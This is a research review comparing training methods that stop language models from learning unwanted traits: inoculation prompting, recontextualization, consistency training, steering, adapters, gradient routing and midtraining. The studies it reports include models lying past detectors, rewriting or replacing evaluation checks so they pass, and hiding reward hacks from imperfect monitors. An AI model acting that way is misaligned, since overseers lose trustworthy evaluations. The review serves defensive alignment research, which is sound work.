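Suppose a model lies with strength b₀ = 0.2 by default and b₀ + b₁ = 0.8 when told to lie, so b₁ = 0.6. A flawed reward favors answers that lie with strength 0.4. Ordinary training on those answers raises b₀ to 0.4. If the same answers follow the request to lie, training instead lowers b₀ + b₁ from 0.8 to 0.4. It subtracts 0.2 from each term, so b₀ falls to zero.

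Azarbal and colleagues tested this with a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. They trained a reward model to prefer undetected lies to honest replies, and honest replies to detected lies. The detector's misses follow a pattern, so a model can learn to lie in ways the detector doesn't catch. If the misses had been random, honest replies would have won 70% of comparisons with lies. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on this reward. With all four pairs of prompts they tried, the model earned more true reward, which counts a lie as zero, than it did with ordinary training.

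Recontextualization performs slightly worse than ordinary training when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, and recontextualization reduced it to 6.0%. The true reward was 1.90 with ordinary training and 1.71 with recontextualization.

In another test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and the researchers trained it on the answer that scored best on an easily gamed measure, such as a keyword count. Using the same prompt for generation and training increased gaming, even when the prompt encouraged gaming. Inoculation can therefore fail when the model writes its own training answers, because the prompt also makes it game the measure more often in those answers. Gaming fell below its starting level when the generation prompt encouraged gaming less than the training prompt did. A general request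 to overfit the evaluation criteria worked better than naming the exact trick, so developers may not need to predict how a model will cheat. The 2026 conference version reports that the method also reduced sycophancy and stopped models from overwriting the code that evaluated them.

Unlike inoculation, recontextualization gives the model examples of restraint under a permissive prompt. Models still misbehaved more when test prompts encouraged misbehavior than when prompts were neutral, but recontextualization also improved most on ordinary training under the encouraging prompts. The models became slightly worse at following instructions. In the lie-detector test, every training prompt could contain a request to lie even when only a quarter of the model's early answers contained a lie, so the model may have learned to ignore requests. Azarbal and colleagues also suspect that the benefit could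 shrink in longer training runs.

### Correct answers that taught a model to cheat

Training on answers generated under a prompt that encourages cheating can make a model cheat more, even if the prompt is removed for training and every answer is correct. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner asked GPT-4o-mini to solve coding problems under a system prompt that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They sampled ten attempts per problem, kept only honest solutions, and trained the model on the resulting 146 examples without the system prompt. The trained model cheated more often than before, even on problems drawn from the same distribution.

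This method is context distillation with the bad outcomes removed. The most obvious explanation for the effect is that some cheating solutions got through the filter. An automatic judge had missed two or three, which the researchers found and removed by hand. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where they didn't need a judge to recognize a cheating answer.

The reasoning before the answers is a better explanation. Half of the reasoning traces contained a reference to a test case, 32% a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% an observation that one of the tests was wrong. Training made such reasoning more likely, along with the honest answers that followed it.

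A small calculation shows how both could happen at once. The chance of cheating is the chance that the model starts thinking about the tests, multiplied by the chance that it then cheats. Suppose these are 10% and 50% before training. If training raises the first to 40% and lowers the second to 30%, the rate of cheating rises from 5% to 12%. If they instead start at 90% and 50%, and training lowers them to 70% and 30%, the rate falls from 45% to 21%.

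The results for other models fit this pattern. The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated at high rates before training. But every model cheated more than it did after training that kept the original system prompt.

The transfer between models is also evidence against a purely "subliminal" explanation, in which a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to the trait, because that effect is usually strongest when the model that wrote the text and the one learning from it share the same starting weights. Training on the answers without the reasoning would be a more direct test. A reader suggested this, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable but had not yet done it.

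The post also compared this training with training on cheating solutions, and found nearly as much cheating after the honest solutions. A reader objected that the cheating solutions had kept the prompt that asked for cheating. Training on them was therefore a form of inoculation, which probably reduced the cheating it produced.

### Showing the wanted behavior under other prompts

Developers can also add examples that show how the model should behave without the inoculation prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* does this for datasets in which nearly every response has both a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as answers in French written in capitals. Its method, stratified inoculation prompting, works as follows:

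1. Pick out a small set of examples that almost certainly lack the unwanted trait.
2. Give these clean examples varied prompts: general ones, unrelated facts, requests for the opposite behavior, and instructions to disobey the inoculation prompt.
3. Put the inoculation prompt before all the other examples.
4. Repeat the clean examples until they fill a quarter of the training set.

The main experiments used 250 clean examples in a training set of about 5,000, so the model saw each one about five times. These examples determine b₀ directly, as do the French answers that Tan and colleagues mixed with inoculated Spanish ones.

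The table compares stratified inoculation with ordinary inoculation on the same 250 clean examples. Ordinary inoculation did not repeat these examples or give them different prompts. Each score is an average over three training runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. Leakage is the average score for the unwanted trait across six kinds of prompt that do not request it.

| Wanted / unwanted trait | Wanted, ordinary | Wanted, stratified | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, stratified | Leakage, all data clean |
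|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / sycophancy | 93.6 | 95.4 | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| French / capitals | 52.9 | 71.2 | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 67.9 | 81.0 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 76.7 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 87.9 | 80.1 | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 82.9 | 90.2 | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

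Leakage fell in all six tests, and the wanted trait became weaker only in the financial one. Some of the remaining leakage isn't due to training. The first model, for example, already scored 27.8 for sycophancy under a standard prompt before training. Emergent misalignment also fell, from 28.5% to 12.6% with financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% with sports advice, and from 29.3% to 10.6% with medical advice.

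A simpler method did nearly as well as stratified inoculation. The researchers discarded the mixed examples and repeated the 250 clean ones for the same number of training steps. On a scale where training on entirely clean data scores 1 for the wanted trait, the simpler method scored 0.91 and stratified inoculation scored 0.97. On a scale where training on entirely mixed data scores 1 for the unwanted trait, leakage was 0.046 with the simpler method and 0.115 with stratified inoculation. The mixed examples therefore helped the model keep the wanted trait but more than doubled the leakage. However, 287 of the simpler method's 600 responses in the financial test were too garbled to score, which is a serious defect and means that its averages leave out many of its failures.

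Leakage rose substantially when some of the examples chosen as clean contained the unwanted trait, but hardly changed when clean examples received the inoculation prompt by mistake. When it is unclear whether an example is clean, inoculating it is therefore safer. Giving all the clean examples one neutral prompt reduced average leakage, and varied prompts reduced it further.

The exact inoculation prompt still works as a trigger. In the French test, 90.6% of letters were capitals in answers to that prompt, compared with 14.0% in answers to other requests for capitals. In the tests with harmful advice, prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt caused the most leakage, such as "You give surprising financial advice" when the inoculation prompt was "You give reckless financial advice".

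The researchers weakened the trigger by making some of the responses after the inoculation prompt clean. When half were clean, the unwanted trait was about half as strong. They also tied the trait to a password in the prompt, which developers could delete from users' requests. Wrong passwords brought out much less of the trait than the right one.

### Copying ordinary behavior onto the trigger

Consistency training works on the trigger directly. It pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped one, which contains the same request plus a cue that changes the model's behavior. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, measure sycophancy as

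P(suggested answer | prompt with the hint) − P(suggested answer | clean prompt).

If a hint from the user raises the chance of an answer from 20% to 65%, the score is 45 points. The score directly measures how much the model conditions on the hint.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) has the model answer the clean prompt and then trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. If π₀ is the model before this training and π the model during it, the loss is

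−log π(y | wrapped prompt), with y drawn from π₀(· | clean prompt).

Another version, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) also uses, compares the model's activations instead of its answers. It minimizes the squared distance between the activations that the two prompts produce.

Gautam and Shah applied the first version to inoculated models. They fine-tuned three open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on dangerous advice about sports, finance or medicine. Each inoculation prompt asked for bad advice on the subject but said that the assistant was otherwise harmless. The resulting models almost never gave misaligned answers without the prompt. The researchers then collected about 200 good answers that each model gave without the prompt, put the inoculation prompt before the questions, and trained the model on these examples for one pass.

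In the sports test, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from between 28.9% and 40.4%, depending on the model, to nearly zero in all three models. The same amount of training on ordinary instructions reduced misalignment only partly, so the extra training alone does not explain the result. The inoculation prompt asked for harmless behavior outside sports, so the models were probably not simply obeying it when they originally gave misaligned answers to general questions, as they could be with an "evil assistant" prompt.

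The effect extended to most of the 17 other prompts Gautam and Shah tried. In the sports test, paraphrases and indirect prompts produced at most 3% misalignment. In the other two tests, every prompt except the strongest request for evil behavior produced at most 4%. They did not report whether the models kept any wanted trait from the harmful data. The training also teaches a model to ignore part of its system prompt, which could make it less likely to follow legitimate instructions.

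Consistency training teaches a model to behave under other prompts as it does under the clean prompt. If a model lies 5% of the time by default and 40% after a trigger, the method can bring the second rate down to 5%. But if it lies 40% of the time by default and 5% when told to be honest, training it to ignore that instruction would bring the second rate up to 40%. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen misalignment a model already has. The method therefore suits an inoculated model only if inoculation has made the default behavior good.

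### Parts that developers can remove

A user can type something close to an inoculation prompt, but cannot restore a component that developers have deleted. In preventative steering, that component is a vector. Researchers average a model's activations when it shows a trait, subtract the average when it does not, and call the difference v. During fine-tuning, they replace the activations h at one layer with h + cv, where c sets the strength. The vector serves the same purpose as an inoculation prompt, and developers remove it after training.

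Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that steering only partly suppressed sycophancy and hallucination. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught one trait or the other, which raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering they tried, c = 3, the scores were still 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for hallucination. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs.

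Steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. In the hallucination runs, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Much of this drop may be a recovery, since the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals. In the sycophancy runs, the changes were small and their direction varied between safety tests. Each result comes from a single run, and the study did not include a search for prompts that bring the trait back.

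*Inoculation Adapters* replaces the vector with trained weights. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The researchers first train one adapter on examples of only the unwanted trait. They freeze it, attach it, and train a second adapter on data with both traits. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

In the two-number model, b₁ is now the frozen adapter, so the second adapter has to learn whatever part of the unwanted trait the first does not supply. A random frozen adapter gave no protection in a control experiment, which is consistent with this. But an adapter trained on an irrelevant trait weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait. The second adapter may have come to depend on the first being present, much as models come to depend on an irrelevant prompt.

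Adapters can work when a prompt cannot elicit the behavior. In one test, the training answers were in French but encoded with a cipher that shifted the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight, and so on, so "le" became "sm". The model could not use this cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt did not prevent it from learning the cipher. With an adapter trained on the cipher, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no plain French.

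The researchers compared the method with inoculation prompting, preventative steering and two other methods in nine setups across five model families. The plain adapters strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted one than prompting or steering did. A second version, in which the model learned when to turn down the frozen adapter, kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed the unwanted one better. A third version, in which the model also learned when to turn down the task adapter, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of any advantage is uncertain. The comparison was slightly unfair to the adapters, because the researchers reported the best of three prompts and the best of three steering vectors in the four setups with emergent misalignment.

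In three of the setups, they also looked for unexpected triggers, using prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its form, shared its keywords or mentioned the same subject. Inoculation prompting left many strong triggers, while plain adapters added none. The two versions with learned controls had some, most clearly the third version. An automated search in two setups found no prompts that made the models with plain adapters significantly more misaligned than the untrained model. It covered 20 conversations per model, so it might have missed rare triggers.

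### Flags that choose which weights learn

In gradient routing, developers use a training-only label to decide which weights each example can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and found that it could confine a capability to one part of a network even when they labelled only some of the relevant examples. Deleting that part then removed the capability.

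*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to reward hacking with imperfect monitors. A toy task shows the problem with such monitors. A model earns 1 point for giving the color of a banana and 0.1 more for adding "actually" or "indeed", but the monitor detects only "actually". If developers penalize flagged answers, the model learns to say "A banana is indeed yellow."

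GRAFT adds two adapters to the model, one to keep and one to delete. Flagged answers update only the adapter to be deleted, at double strength, while unflagged answers update both. The reward is unchanged, so the model earns nothing extra by hiding its hacks from the monitor. The detectable hack also still earns reward, which reduces the pressure to find another one.

As in *Memorization Sinks*, the part that developers keep could come to rely on the part they later remove. Ward and colleagues therefore also train the kept adapter by itself on tasks that do not allow hacking.

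The researchers tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returned its solution and the code that checked it. The model could replace the check with one that always passed, remove a constraint from it, or substitute an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the always-passing check. A penalty for flagged answers eliminated that hack, but the model then removed a constraint from the check in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the full model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of answers during training. After they deleted the second adapter, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

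When both adapters were updated on every answer and one was then deleted, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so the flags were essential. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and they improved the desired skill less. Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents that sometimes hacked. The model never hacked, even when given prompts meant to elicit hacking, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered records.

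GRAFT needs both a monitor that detects at least some of the misbehavior and related tasks on which the misbehavior is impossible. In six small test environments, the researchers had no such separate tasks and instead penalized flagged answers when training the kept adapter alone. Undetected hacks still did not become dominant.

### A token with an invented meaning

Inoculation prompts use ordinary words, so ordinary prompts can resemble them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tries to avoid this by using a new token that has no meaning at first. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of generated documents describing AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" context, marked by the new token, and behave well elsewhere. After teaching the model to hold conversations, they fine-tuned it on dangerous advice with the token in the system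 prompt, then tested it without the token.

The model gave dangerous advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts without the special documents or the new token. On broader tests, misalignment fell from 41% to 17%. Inoculation prompting did better on dangerous advice and about equally well on the broader tests. The model also kept wanted styles such as German and Shakespearean English, although capitals and poetic style transferred less than with inoculation prompting.

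The behavior was not limited to contexts with the token. The table shows the results when the researchers described a similar context in ordinary words instead.

| Test prompt | Dangerous advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

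Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, the rate of such advice was 0.00 or 0.02 for all four prompts. The word "quarantine" brought dangerous advice back to about the level of the model without the special documents. A new token starts without associations, but the documents had to explain it in ordinary words, which may be how those words also became triggers.

The format of a request could also become a trigger. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, researchers rewarded models for dangerous advice and for obeying formatting rules. Adding formatting rules to the test questions then made the models more misaligned, even without the token.

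More documents did not steadily improve the results. In runs from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens, dangerous advice was least common at 300 million, at a rate of 0.26, and rose to 0.38 at 1.8 billion. The researchers suggest that the model may have absorbed the descriptions of misbehavior better than the statement that they applied only in quarantine, as in *Negation Neglect*. The recipe did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broader misalignment but not dangerous advice.

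### With cues and without them

The table compares how well each method suppresses the unwanted trait without cues and with cues, and how well the model retains what the developers wanted it to learn. The second column shows what training teaches the model about how to behave outside the context that contains the unwanted trait.

| Method | Data from outside that context | Without cues | With cues | Wanted traits or skills |
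|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recontextualization | None required, but shows restraint under permissive prompts | Less misbehavior than ordinary training | Largest gain over ordinary training | Mostly kept, with slightly worse instruction following |
| Stratified inoculation | Clean examples under varied prompts | Close to training on clean data | Much less leakage, but the exact prompt still works | Better than ordinary inoculation in five of six tests |
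| Consistency training after inoculation | The model's own good answers, copied to the trigger | Near zero | Near zero for most prompts | Not reported |
| Preventative steering | None | Partial | Not tested by Tang and colleagues | General knowledge kept |
| Plain inoculation adapters | None | Strong | No new triggers found in three tests | Weaker than with inoculation prompting |
| GRAFT | Tasks without hacking, with one adapter off | Near zero | No hacking in the 32-billion-parameter test | Kept |
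| Inoculation midtraining | Descriptions of good behavior | Partial | Misbehavior returns | Kept to varying degrees |

Methods that train on examples from several contexts depend less on how the model happens to generalize, but they protect least in contexts the examples don't cover. Stratified inoculation includes no good answers under the exact inoculation prompt unless developers add them, and that prompt remains the strongest trigger. Consistency training supplies those answers and provides most of the missing protection.

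Preventative steering and plain adapters provide no examples of the finished model's behavior. They assume that the removable part has absorbed the trait and that the rest of the model will work once that part is removed. The adapter results show that this can leave few triggers even without contrasting data. Inoculation midtraining shows that the removable part must be out of the user's reach, because deleting a token does not delete the words the model has learned to associate with it.

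These studies used different models, traits and test prompts, so the rates in different rows are not directly comparable. Even within one study, the ranking of methods can change with the task. When Ward and colleagues changed their arithmetic test so that only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.
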